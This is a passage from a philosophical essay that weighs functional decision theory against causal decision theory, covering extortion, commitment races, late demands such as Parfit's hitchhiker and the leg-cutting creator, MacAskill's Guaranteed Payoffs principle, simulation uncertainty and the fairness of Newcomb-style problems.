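Those costs explain the predictor's rule, but FDT's advice in Bomb doesn't depend on them. Under the rule, the predictor spares people it predicts will refuse, so refusing is the better policy even if the predictor is a machine with no motives. Where the rule came from does matter for late demands, because there the predictor rewards people it predicts will pay.

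The inventor also compares these cases to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the split, neither gets anything. Real responders often reject lopsided offers, and proposers learn to make fairer ones. A responder who rejects $1 out of $10 loses $1 in that round, but one whom the proposer expects to reject anything below $4 will get $4.

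The comparison supports refusing threats, but the same reasoning can make an FDT responder the extortioner. If the proposer predicts the responder's policy well and makes the best response to it, a responder who insists on $9 gets $9, because the proposer prefers $1 to nothing. An FDT responder would therefore adopt that policy. But if the proposer has already resolved never to offer more than $1, a responder who takes that resolution as fixed accepts $1. The result depends on which player treats the other's policy as given.

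Describing the predictor as a player also leaves open what that player wants. The arsonist might enjoy burning refusers' barns so much that he would do it for nothing. His rule is then his best response to every farmer, and refusing doesn't deter him. The motive is also open in the case of the being who creates people it expects to cut off their legs. Heighn's restatement of that case specifies how well the being predicts, whom it creates and how the outcomes rank for the person, but not what the being wants. If it wants people to cut off their legs, and would rather create nobody than someone who keeps them, then a person whose policy is to keep them still won't exist. Keeping them is the better policy only if the being would prefer a person with legs to no person, and would create one on foreseeing that it could get nothing else.

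### Does pragmatic FDT decline extortion?

Under the inventor's exception for extortion, the agent reverts to causal decision theory (CDT), so the person in the leg-cutting case would keep their legs. But the person may not need the exception, and it may not apply to them.

Whether the CDT option beats the best alternative policy depends on when the agent compares them. Suppose, as before, that life with legs is worth 100, life without them 60 and not existing 0, and that the predictor is 99% accurate. Someone who uses the knowledge that they already exist values the CDT option of keeping their legs at 100 and the policy of cutting them off at 59.4, so they keep their legs without needing an exception for extortion. But the hitchhiker who makes the same comparison in the city values refusing at $1,000,000 and the policy of paying at $989,010, and so refuses, as the driver will have foreseen.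 If the agent instead uses the odds from before it knew anything, keeping the legs is worth 1 and cutting them off is worth 59.4. The hitchhiker then pays, and the person cuts off their legs unless the exception applies.

The exception probably doesn't apply, because the being demands nothing and may gain nothing. If the being counts as an extortioner anyway, the agent reverts to CDT and keeps their legs. But the being will probably have foreseen this and created nobody, so the agent loses the advantage that FDT was supposed to provide. And if giving a benefit only to people predicted to give something up for it makes someone an extortioner, the driver in the desert is one too.

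Reverting to CDT would also be the wrong response to ordinary blackmail, because CDT agents pay it. The company in the ransomware story is safe because it sticks to its policy of refusing. So the exception has to cover the arsonist who burns first, but not the blackmailer who writes first or the driver. Pragmatic FDT has no test that sorts the cases this way.

### The race to commit first

A known policy of extortion can make a strategic victim pay, just as a known policy of refusal can deter a strategic extortioner. *The Commitment Races problem*, which names the difficulty, considers agents who choose whatever has the best consequences given what they have learned. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it already knows about. A farmer who learns that the arsonist has irrevocably committed to the burning rule does best by paying, while an arsonist who learns that the farmer has irrevocably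 committed to refusing does best by staying at home. Each therefore wants to commit before learning of the other's commitment.

"First" here refers to the order in which each party learns things and makes up its mind, not to clock time. An arsonist may live a century after a farmer and still have committed himself before modelling how farmers respond. A farmer who correctly anticipates such an arsonist can no longer influence that commitment. The post concludes that agents of this kind have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible, so that learning about other people's commitments later cannot make them give in.

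The danger is that both sides commit this way. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes two parties who each commit to a severe threat before looking at what the other has done, and regret it once they look. In the farm case, the arsonist commits to burning the barn of any farmer predicted to refuse, the farmer commits to refusing, and the expected losses are 990 for the farmer and 49.5 for the arsonist. If neither had committed, neither would have lost anything.

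A blackmailer who has trouble getting FDT agents to pay can also try to commit first. He can bind himself to threaten everybody, regardless of how he predicts they will respond. Once an FDT agent takes that rule as given, refusing costs 1,000 and paying costs 100, so the agent pays. If the blackmailer bound himself only because he expected the agent to pay, a victim whose refusal he would have foreseen could have deterred him. But he may also have bound himself to ignore predicted refusals when making that choice. Each further step changes the graph, and FDT's formula does not specify where to stop.

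Imitating a CDT agent does not always help either. Suppose a driver rescues CDT hitchhikers out of kindness but charges FDT hitchhikers because they will pay. The FDT hitchhikers could avoid the fare by acting like CDT agents, so the driver resolves in advance to abandon any who try. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this driver unfair for treating people differently according to their decision procedure, and they grant that no theory is safe from such treatment. But an extortioner has good reason to look for victims whose decision procedure makes them pay.

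One proposed remedy is a compulsory delay before commitments become binding. During the delay, each party can see what the others have committed to, and at the end it confirms or withdraws its own commitment. This would prevent some conflicting commitments between parties who had agreed to the delay in advance, but the decision at the end can start another race to commit first. An extortioner who prefers to commit at once also has no reason to agree to the delay.

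### Guards and inmates

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, FDT agents need no special way to commit themselves, because they always act as they would have committed to act. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that the formula in their paper does not support this claim when two copies of an agent have different roles.

Someone copies a deterministic agent and makes the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Chance makes one copy the guard and the other the inmate. Each learns its own role, and they cannot communicate. The payoffs are:

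| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | Inmate 3, guard 4 | Inmate −5, guard 6 |
| Inmate defects | Inmate 5, guard −4 | Inmate −1, guard 0 |

With the paper's formula, an FDT agent that learns it is the guard intervenes on F(guard), the output of its procedure for that observation. The inmate's act comes from F(inmate), and neither output depends on the other because a function can give different outputs for different inputs. The guard therefore treats the inmate's act as given and defects, which gives the guard a higher payoff whatever the inmate does. The inmate defects for the same reason. They get −1 and 0, when cooperation would have given them 3 and 4. An agent that knew about this game in advance would have bound itself to cooperate in either role, so it would not have chosen to follow the published formula.

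According to the post, intervening on F(guard) doesn't change F(inmate), even if both outputs come from a deeper computation that the copies share. The intervention cuts the arrows that lead into F(guard), so it has no effect on the deeper computation.

The problem can be fixed by intervening on the policy, which determines both outputs. Before the roles are known, cooperating in both is worth an average of 3.5, cooperating in only one is worth 0.5, and defecting in both is worth −0.5. An agent that chooses a policy therefore cooperates in both roles. A commenter, Menotim, pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version, and an update to the post now limits its argument to the formula in the paper.

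The repair works for extortion between copies. Suppose chance makes one copy of an agent the arsonist and another the farmer. A policy of extorting as arsonist and paying as farmer averages (99.5 − 110)/2 = −5.25, while a policy of leaving barns alone averages 0, so copies that choose policies do not extort each other. But most extortioners are not copies of their victims. A farmer choosing a policy against a stranger still has to decide whether another policy would have changed the stranger's rule. If the rule is fixed, the best policy includes paying.

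### Telling a threat from an offer

Many people would like FDT agents to follow a simpler rule of refusing threats and accepting fair offers. The rule would let the hitchhiker pay the driver and the farmer defy the arsonist. To apply it, an agent needs a baseline for judging whether the other party is making things worse or better.

An obvious way to tell a threat from an offer is to ask what would have happened without the other party. The arsonist is making a threat because the barn would be standing without him, and the driver is making an offer because the hitchhiker would be dead otherwise. But without the being who creates leg-cutters, the person would never have existed, and they prefer life without legs to no life. By this test the being has also made an offer, so someone who accepts such offers cuts off their legs.

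A narrower baseline removes only the demand. Against this baseline, every late demand is a pure loss. A farmer whose barn has survived would be 100 better off if the letter had never come, and the hitchhiker in the city would be $1,000 better off if the driver forgot to ask. The baseline therefore treats the driver and the arsonist alike. It doesn't clearly apply to the leg-cutting case, which has no demand to remove.

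The agent could instead ask whether the other party's message is better or worse news than the agent expected. A driver stopping in the desert is better news than expected, and a blackmail letter is worse. But a farmer who has received the arsonist's letter every autumn for ten years expects the next one, so by this test long-established extortion does not count as a threat. The test cannot be applied to the leg-cutting case, because the person had no expectations before they existed.

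A more detailed definition counts something as blackmail when three conditions hold:

- Someone has harmed the agent relative to a default.
- The agent must now choose between an act that is better for that person and one that is worse for them.
- In the short term, the agent would prefer the act that is better for that person.

The third condition is met when a victim can still save his reputation by paying. It excludes the arsonist who burns first, because after the fire the farmer's short-term interest is to keep the money. On this definition, the farmer needs only ordinary good sense to refuse the arsonist, not a policy against blackmail. FDT agents pay in precisely the cases where the harm comes first, so a ban on giving in to blackmail, defined this way, would not stop them.

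Fairness might serve as a baseline. Players of the ultimatum game could reject anything below half, and parties who commit before looking could demand no more than an obvious fair share. This avoids incompatible demands if everyone agrees on what is fair. If one side thinks 6 out of 10 is fair and the other insists on 5, both get nothing. In the leg-cutting case, there may be nothing to divide, because the person's loss benefits nobody. Refusing an unfair bargain with a fixed rule also still means not existing.

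The remaining proposal replaces the baseline with the question of whether the other party models the agent well enough that a policy of refusal would have prevented the harm. This gives sensible advice about the strategic arsonist, the machine and the driver. But an agent needs to know a good deal about the other party to apply it, and a capable extortioner can pretend to be too crude to predict anyone. Recognising a threat also no longer helps the agent decide, because "threat" now just means a case where refusing is the better policy, and the agent has to work that out first.

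## Whether known facts should settle the choice

To work out whether a policy of refusal would have prevented a harm, an agent has to think about what somebody else knew and intended before the agent had any choice to make. Critics of FDT think the agent can skip all this. By the time it chooses, it knows what happened, and they argue as follows:

1. The agent knows what the predictor did.
2. Nothing the agent does now will change what the predictor did.
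3. Given what the predictor did, one of the agent's options is better for it than the others.
4. An agent should take the option that is best given the facts it knows and cannot change.

So the agent should take that option. The person in the leg-cutting case should keep their legs, the blackmail victim should pay the dollar, and the agent in Bomb should give up $100 and take the Right box.

Critics seldom state the fourth step, because they find it too obvious. When FDT's defenders say that a blackmailer would probably have left alone someone who would refuse, Schwarz answers, "You are being blackmailed." omnizoid relies on the same step in the leg-cutting case, writing, "You already exist!" Schwarz made the assumption explicit in a later comment, agreeing that he generally considers how a situation came about irrelevant to which choice is right in it.

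Some defenders told Bentham's Bulldog that it was unfair to describe the FDT agent in Bomb as burning "for no benefit", since the agent benefits from having a procedure that would take Left. Bentham's Bulldog replied that when the agent acts, it knows the act will bring no benefit.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill defends the fourth step only for agents who are certain of the facts. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that someone who is certain of the state of the world, and of how much utility each action would yield, should choose the action that yields the most. MacAskill thinks that such a person doesn't need expected utility theory, that any plausible decision theory must satisfy the principle, and that every form of FDT violates it.

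He expects the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. He answers that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever it counts as evidence, and that a very similar principle about near-certainty would serve him just as well. In Bomb, the agent can be far from certain. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, then by the critics' reckoning Right is better whenever the chance of a bomb in Left exceeds 1 in 10,000.

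Abram Demski objected that an agent with no uncertainty would also know what it was about to do. But the principle doesn't require complete certainty, because a person can know exactly what two boxes contain and still be deciding what to do.

Several people who commented on MacAskill's essay thought Guaranteed Payoffs itself was mistaken. One, who worked at MIRI, described a bet with a good predictor on a fair coin. If the agent calls the toss correctly, it can demand $2, and if it calls wrongly, it owes $1 but can back out. The predictor pays the $2 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing, and the bet has no other effect on the agent's life. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that has lost should back out, because paying costs $1 and gains it nothing.

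With a predictor who is 99% accurate, an agent whose policy is to pay gains 0.5 × 0.99 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.49 per bet on average. An agent whose policy is to back out gains 0.5 × 0.01 × $2 = $0.01. Paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is more than 75% accurate.

Another commenter gave the example of a suspect who hates lying. When he is innocent, he does best to say so, but if he always does that, his silence when guilty will give him away. He may therefore prefer to stay silent even when innocent. This is a weaker counterexample than the bet, because a suspect who expects further questioning has an ordinary causal reason to stay silent now. A third commenter mentioned nuclear deterrence, in which a government that has already been attacked gains nothing by striking back.

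A critic can accept that people who obey the principle make worse betting partners and are less able to deter others, and still think that the agent who has lost the toss would be throwing a dollar away. MacAskill himself distinguishes the right act from the right sort of person to be.

### Rare disasters

An FDT agent in Bomb burns only if the predictor errs, which she does once in a trillion trillion predictions. In *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn counts the cases and finds that FDT agents save $100 in all but one. The commenter from MIRI compared MacAskill to someone who sees that a plane has crashed and calls the passengers morons for boarding it. Demski compared him to a gambler who complains about a sensible bet after losing it.

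In both comparisons, the person decides before getting the bad news, whereas the agent in Bomb already has it when deciding. A closer comparison would be a passenger who learns at the gate that this plane will crash and boards anyway because planes rarely crash. Bentham's Bulldog says the rarity of the case does not matter.

One commenter thought MacAskill's numbers trigger a bias. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them $100 and had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, although they take greater risks every day. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. An FDT agent then takes Left if the accuracy is above about 91%. At 95%, a policy of taking Left costs $50 on average, and a policy of paying to avoid the fine costs $95. This version is easier to judge calmly, but it makes the reply that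 the bad outcome is rare much weaker, because one FDT agent in twenty sees the fine and accepts it rather than pay $100.

The rarity of a disaster affects how well a policy does on average, but it doesn't make burning better than paying $100 for the agent who has to choose between them. Someone who replies that the disaster is rare has accepted the first three steps of the critics' argument and still needs to explain why the choice should be judged by cases other than the one the agent is in.

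### The decision inside the predictor

Heighn disputes the second step. He argues that one cannot call a predictor extremely accurate and then expect the agent to reason as if the forecast were independent of its decision. He thinks pointing to the bomb in Left is as irrelevant as pointing out that Parfit's hitchhiker is already in town. One critic says Left might make sense for someone choosing before the boxes were open. Heighn answers, as he did about the blackmailer, that the decision first takes place inside the predictor's model.

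Heighn is right about an agent who has not yet looked. For that agent, the chance of a bomb is one in a trillion trillion if it takes Left and nearly 1 if it takes Right. Once it has seen the bomb, the chance is 1 whichever box it takes, so even EDT agents take Right. The predictor's record makes it very surprising for anyone who sees the bomb to take Left, but doing so would still set it off.

Heighn therefore needs the link between decision and forecast to matter even after the agent has learned the forecast. An FDT agent treats it as mattering by leaving the observation out of its expected-value calculation. The link explains how FDT reaches its verdict, but it gives a critic no reason to leave the observation out. The case of the psychological twins is the most persuasive example of such a link mattering, but it doesn't provide a reason either, because the agent who cooperates there has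 not seen what her twin did.

### The simulated agent

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) disputes the first step, that the agent knows what the predictor did. If the predictor's simulation saw a bomb too, an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether the bomb is real. The essay compares this to waking in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss, without knowing the result. A box in the room holds $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if it came up tails, so taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. Asking what the sleeper should do if the coin came up tails is pointless, because the sleeper can't know that it did. According to the essay, MacAskill makes the same mistake when he says that an FDT agent takes Left knowing full well that it will burn.

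Bentham's Bulldog has two answers. One is to stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so that any conscious agent knows they are not the simulation. The other is that decision theorists generally assume a self-interested agent, and a selfish simulation would have no reason to help the real agent by choosing Left.

Suppose, to give the reply its best chance, that the simulation is conscious and that both agents care only about what happens to the real one. Even a CDT agent might then take Left, because a simulated choice really does cause the forecast. But the sums depend on what the agent expects to do:

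- An agent who expects to take Right should think that the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, which makes the chance of being real about one half. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, taking Left has an expected cost of $500,000, compared with $100 for taking Right.
- An agent who expects to take Left should think that the real agent almost never sees a bomb. It is therefore almost certainly the simulation, and taking Left costs practically nothing.

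Expecting to choose an option gives the agent a reason to choose it. One commenter on MacAskill's essay argued for taking Left because, the commenter said, the agent is almost certainly a simulation, but that is true only of agents who would take Left anyway.

When a demand comes late, a CDT agent that is unsure whether it is real or simulated has a reason to comply, though it will give up less than an FDT agent would. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor gives a benefit worth B to agents it predicts will give up something worth c. The CDT agent expects to comply and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. If it complies, the real agent ends up with B − c either way. If it refuses, the real agent ends up with B if the refuser was real and nothing if the refuser was the simulation, an average of B/2. So the CDT agent complies only if c is less than half of B, while an FDT agent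 would give up nearly all of B. If the CDT agent values existence at 100 with legs and 60 without them, it cuts off its legs, because 60 is more than 50. The sleeper who has to give up half the value of waking is indifferent.

These sums no longer favour paying if the agent is selfish, and the people who discussed this under MacAskill's essay did not resolve the problem. One commenter attributed it to the goals that updateless decision theory allows. An updateless agent ranks whole histories of the world, and the ranking cannot mark one person in the history as "me", so the agent has to be altruistic towards its copies. Another commenter replied that even a selfish person would want to commit, before opening their eyes, to taking Left. The first agreed, but said that a selfish person who had not committed could claim that it was now rational to take Right, and did not know how to answer this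 without showing that selfish values are somehow wrong. The second conceded that taking Right would be rational for that person.

The second commenter suggested that the person could adopt updateless decision theory from that moment on, with goals that counted only copies who had failed to bind themselves and had seen the bomb. That person would also take Right. The first commenter found these goals a strange substitute for ordinary selfishness and thought people might hesitate to adopt them. The same commenter considered this a serious problem for a theory of human choice but not for the design of AI systems, since nobody has to give an AI selfish values.

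The concession matters for late demands because critics usually describe these demands as choices about the agent's own life and body. If ordinary selfish concern is reasonable, the person with legs still has a reason to keep them, even though that person might be a simulation.

A critic can also remove the simulation from the example, for example by having the predictor analyse the agent's brain instead. In the comments on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, someone asked whether FDT depends on the agent wondering if it is simulated, and another commenter said it does not. If that commenter is right, uncertainty about being simulated may make FDT's verdict easier to accept in some cases, but it can't justify the verdict.

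### Impossible and hypothetical victims

A perfect blackmailer never blackmails an FDT agent. A commenter called artifax used this to object to Schwarz's claim that people facing blackmail fare better if they follow CDT, because the blackmailed FDT agent in that comparison could not exist. The commenter also showed that imagining an impossible case leads to a contradiction. Suppose a CDT agent sees a million dollars in an infallible predictor's transparent box. The box must contain the million, because the agent can see it, but it must also be empty, because the agent is going to take both boxes. From this one can prove both that the agent should take both boxes and that it should take only one.

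Schwarz's answer about Procreation was that he had meant all his cases to be probabilistic. That answer applies here too, because the contradiction disappears if the predictor is fallible.

dxu, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, made a related criticism that also covers fallible predictors, and a reader passed it on to Schwarz. dxu points out that an outcome can depend on what somebody would do in a situation that never arises. A blackmailer who is deciding whether to write considers a hypothetical victim who has received the letter, and one could tell the whole story from that victim's point of view. Victims therefore should not assume that they are real. On dxu's account, their own decision determines which they are. Those who pay are almost certainly real, while those who refuse are very likely hypothetical, and their refusal protects a real person who never gets a letter.

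Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. He understood what dxu probably meant, but saw no argument that it was relevant to rational choice. His confidence seems justified. Someone who is reading a letter and wondering how to respond exists, because a person the blackmailer merely imagines isn't wondering about anything. This would not hold if the blackmailer imagined the victim in such detail that the imagined victim was conscious. In that case, dxu's reply becomes the one about simulation and has the same problem with selfish agents.

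### What happens when the forecast is right

These replies mostly address threats, and they work less well for late demands. In Bomb, an FDT agent suffers only if the predictor is wrong, whereas it pays a late demand every time the predictor is right. The table gives the share of FDT agents that take an option they know is worse for them, assuming the payoffs make this the best policy.

| Case | When it happens | Accuracy 99% | Perfect predictor |
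|---|---|---|---|
| A blackmailer writes only to people he expects to pay | He wrongly forecasts payment | 1% | 0% |
| A being creates only people it expects to cut off their legs | It rightly forecasts cutting | 99% | 100% |
| An arsonist burns the barns of expected refusers, then writes to everyone | The letter arrives | 100% | 100% |
| A predictor bets on a coin | The agent loses the toss | 50% | 50% |

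Heighn says that taking Left in Bomb is analogous to paying the driver after reaching town, and just as rational. Both acts violate Guaranteed Payoffs. But almost no FDT agent ever burns, while about 99 out of 100 hitchhikers who follow FDT reach town and pay. A defender of FDT can therefore say that the bad case hardly ever happens in Bomb, but not in the hitchhiker case. In the leg-cutting case, with the values used earlier, each FDT agent the being considers loses an average of 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 from amputation. That loss is not negligible, so a defender has to argue that it is worth bearing.

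When a demand comes after the benefit, few of the people who have received the benefit would refuse. A defender might say that the advice to keep one's legs is for these few, since nearly everyone the being creates will cut theirs off. But the critics' advice is for anyone who exists and has legs, even if few of them would follow it.

A perfect predictor protects FDT from the objection in the case of threats, because no FDT agent then suffers the harm. In the leg-cutting case, however, it guarantees that every FDT agent the being creates will lose their legs. A person who keeps their legs is now impossible, and the person who cuts them off is, in dxu's terms, the real one. People do not usually think that a foolish choice becomes wise because somebody was certain to foresee it, though a defender could say that it is pointless to recommend a choice that nobody in that position will make.

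artifax quoted Nate Soares's claim that all decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions. The idea is that an agent avoids a bad outcome by being such that the outcome could not consistently occur. An FDT agent facing a perfect blackmailer does this by refusing, which makes it impossible for him to send the letter. A policy of cutting off one's legs similarly rules out being passed over by the creator. But a person who is deciding whether to pick up the saw already knows that the creator did not pass them over.

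### Judging a choice from before the forecast

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski replies that one should judge a decision by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent has observed anything. This reply covers late demands as well as threats. By this standard, it makes no difference whether FDT agents suffer the loss rarely or nearly always.

Demski thinks that critics cannot keep prior probabilities out of their own examples. If the predictor is fallible, her error rate is part of the description of the case. If she is perfect, the critic has to explain what it means to consider a choice that contradicts her forecast. Demski admits that MacAskill describes Bomb from the perspective of someone who has already seen the bomb, and that going back to the prior probabilities in a sense changes the problem. He justifies doing so with a rule that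 every decision problem should include a well-specified way of putting agents into it. One can then judge agents by how well they cope with the whole process, including the part that determines what they see.

Suppose someone describes the two boxes, one with a bomb in it and the other costing $100, without mentioning a predictor. CDT and EDT agents treat this as the same choice as Bomb, but an FDT agent treats it as a different problem and takes Right.

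Demski also compares the dispute to two standards for judging a plan in a one-player game. The first is whether the plan has the best average result from the start, and the second is whether it is the best way to continue from every point the player might reach. He says that FDT follows the first standard and CDT the second. In an ordinary game where the player forgets nothing, the two standards agree at every point the player has some chance of reaching, because a plan that went wrong at such a point would also have a lower average result. They can differ when a predictor is involved, so examples without one don't help in choosing between them.

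MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper never states Demski's standard. He quotes their description of an FDT agent, who takes the act with the best expected result across the cases she imagines, even if she does badly in the world she observes. He sees no reason to judge people by how they do in worlds they are not in, and adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by such a test if one chose the right worlds. The commenter from MIRI, who accepts FDT, grants that the step from considering what lies downstream of a choice to considering everything connected with it needs justification, and finds the existing case for it less compelling than they would like.

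If the predictor is fallible and runs no conscious simulation, an FDT agent can accept the first three steps of the critics' argument, as long as the second says only that no present act will alter the past. The two sides disagree at the fourth step, over whether what the agent has learned should restrict the outcomes it compares. Learning that one exists, or that there is a bomb in Left, changes both sides' beliefs. A critic then compares only the outcomes consistent with everything the agent has learned, while an FDT agent still compares some that it knows did not happen.

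Someone who rejects the fourth step still has to say how much knowledge to set aside. The commenter from MIRI says that an FDT agent should do well from the "natural" starting point, not from just any starting point. For a hitchhiker, this is presumably the desert, before learning whether the driver would help. The person in the leg-cutting case was never in such an earlier position, because they did not exist before the creator acted.

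The choice of starting point can also reverse the advice. Suppose there might have been a second being, which creates only people it expects would keep their legs if the first being had made them. Both beings are 99% accurate, and exactly one of them exists. A person finds out that the first being made them. If they reason from a point at which they already know this, cutting is worth 59.4 and keeping is worth 1, as before. If they go back one step further and give each being an even chance, the expected values are:

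- Cut: 0.5 × 0.99 × 60 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 30.2
- Keep: 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.99 × 100 = 50

An FDT agent who starts from there keeps their legs, and would cut them off only if the earlier probability that the first being made them was above about 63%. Demski would say that the description of the problem fixes the starting point, and omnizoid's description mentions only one being. But the person learned which being made them by observing the world, just as they learned that they have legs. An FDT agent who sets aside the fact that they have legs when comparing outcomes needs a reason not to set aside which being made them.

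## Whether a profitable disposition makes the act rational

Defenders of FDT usually answer that agents who set such facts aside do better. Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking only the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem: CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to do so if they had advance notice, FDT agents never have a reason to avoid learning something, and FDT agents end up with more utility. They put most weight on the last. They remark that even a supporter of CDT would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and they find it strange that a parent might have to hide the decision theory textbooks to keep her from adopting the "correct" theory and doing worse.

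Applied to late demands, the argument has two premises. One is that agents disposed to pay do better than agents disposed to refuse. The other is that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that does best.

### Whom to count

Whether payers do better depends on whom one compares. One can average over everyone who might meet the predictor, or only over those who have reached the point of choosing. With the figures from the earlier cases, the averages are:

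| Case | Everyone who might meet the predictor | Only those who face the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-cutting, 99% accuracy | Cutters 59.4, keepers 1 | Cutters 60, keepers 100 |
| Hitchhiker, 99% accuracy | Payers $989,010, refusers $10,000 | Payers $999,000, refusers $1,000,000 |
| Mechanical Blackmail, refusers threatened 0.09% of the time | Payers −$1,000, refusers −$900 | Payers −$1,000, refusers −$1,000,000 |

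The disposition that FDT favours does better in every comparison in the middle column and worse in every comparison in the right column. Schwarz accepts both sets of figures. He agrees that it makes sense to credit FDT agents for facing fewer threats, at least when their own dispositions are the reason, and that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally win by that standard, though he admits he can't prove that his is the better test.

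The middle column is also harder to interpret in the leg-cutting case than in the others. Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem are visibly poorer than one-boxers, and a traveller could in principle count the dead refusers in the hitchhiker's desert, but nobody could find the people whom the creator passed over. A survey of the living would find many people without legs, at 60 each, and a few with legs, at 100 each. To get 59.4 and 1, one has to include people who never existed and score them at zero. The familiar taunt that one-boxers are richer than two-boxers has no counterpart here, because among people who exist, those who kept their legs are better off.

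Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, runs a population test in which FDT agents compete against CDT and EDT agents. Topper argues that all three theories are attempts to maximise expected utility, so people could set aside the metaphysical disputes and use whichever does so most effectively. But an evolutionary contest rewards agents for multiplying, which isn't always good for them. If a being made only people who would cut off their legs, that disposition would spread despite harming them. Pacific salmon, similarly, reproduce successfully but die soon after they spawn.

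Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example of CDT doing badly, because everyone in it gets the same bad offer. An agent meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death keeps an appointment book based on perfect predictions, so he will be wherever she is. She can flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. A CDT agent thinks she would be safer in Aleppo if she expects to stay, and safer in Damascus if she expects to flee. On one way of settling this, due to the philosopher James Joyce, she stays with probability 50.05% and otherwise flees. She dies either way, and also loses about $500 on average.

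Suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of living, worth $500,000. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that the CDT agent declines, because she treats Death's location as independent of hers and so thinks she already has about an even chance without the coin. Schwarz replies that most defenders of CDT would deny that it gets such cases wrong. Even if they are mistaken, the agent in Damascus has not read the appointment book, whereas someone facing a late demand in effect has.

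### Fair problems

No decision theory does best against every agent. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures anyone who believes in FDT, and points out that in the actual world FDT's followers have to put up with philosophers thinking they are silly. Yudkowsky and Soares grant the general point. They describe a rule that always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet, which would do very well with a predictor who rewarded exactly the people who followed it.

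Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, they say, because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box. They know of no intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

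Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but the FDT agent always loses and others may not. It would be fairer to compare her result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of himself does, but they don't know how to find the equivalent problem for another agent in general.

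In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz devised a case called Newcomb's Revenge that tests the restriction. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She left the opaque box empty if she concluded that the agent would take one box there, and put $1 million in it if she concluded that the agent would take both.

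Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, and Schwarz assumes that everyone does. What they find depends on how they would behave in the other problem. If the predictions are right, the payoffs are:

| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

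Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection with a similar case. Schwarz thinks the two problems are equally far-fetched and equally fair, since each demon gives a million to anyone she believes to have the disposition she favours. If r is the share of Revenge cases among an agent's encounters with such demons, a one-boxing disposition earns more on average when

(1 − r) × $999,000 > r × $1,000,000

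that is, when r is below about 49.97%. So the disposition pays only if the agent is more likely to meet the original demon than the vengeful one.

A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that the world does work this way. People constantly judge others' characters to decide whether to trust them, and someone who would honour that trust gets opportunities that an opportunist doesn't. Hardly anyone punishes people for being trustworthy. This is a good reason to bring up children to be honest, but it supports FDT less than the commenter thinks. Most of these dealings are repeated or affect a reputation, and in those cases CDT recommends honesty too. And if we can ignore vengeful demons because they are rare, we can also ignore beings who create only people who will cut off their legs, since a readiness to do that for such a being brings no benefit in ordinary life.

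The other reply is that agents in Newcomb's Revenge are punished for a disposition, not for the act at hand. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. In the Revenge case, nothing an agent does with these two boxes, however predictable, makes the million appear. This difference answers Schwarz's charge that the cases are completely alike. It also lets the leg-cutting case count as fair, because the creator cares only about whether the person would cut.

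But this reply depends on where the dilemma at hand begins. For an FDT agent, the dilemma of the transparent boxes includes the possibility that the right-hand box is empty, whereas for a CDT agent who sees a million, it starts with both boxes full. Schwarz raised a similar difficulty when he refereed the paper. Defenders of CDT will say that even the ordinary Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome depends both on what the agent does now and on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

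One can also define the problem more broadly than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Someone who expects to meet either demon, and doesn't know which, faces one larger problem that includes both. The outcome of that larger problem depends only on the agent's behaviour within it. An FDT agent that gave the two demons even odds would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and gain $500 more on average than an agent that took one. So Newcomb's Revenge shows that FDT agents take one box only if they ignore vengeful demons or think them less common than Newcomb's demon, not that FDT agents must lose.

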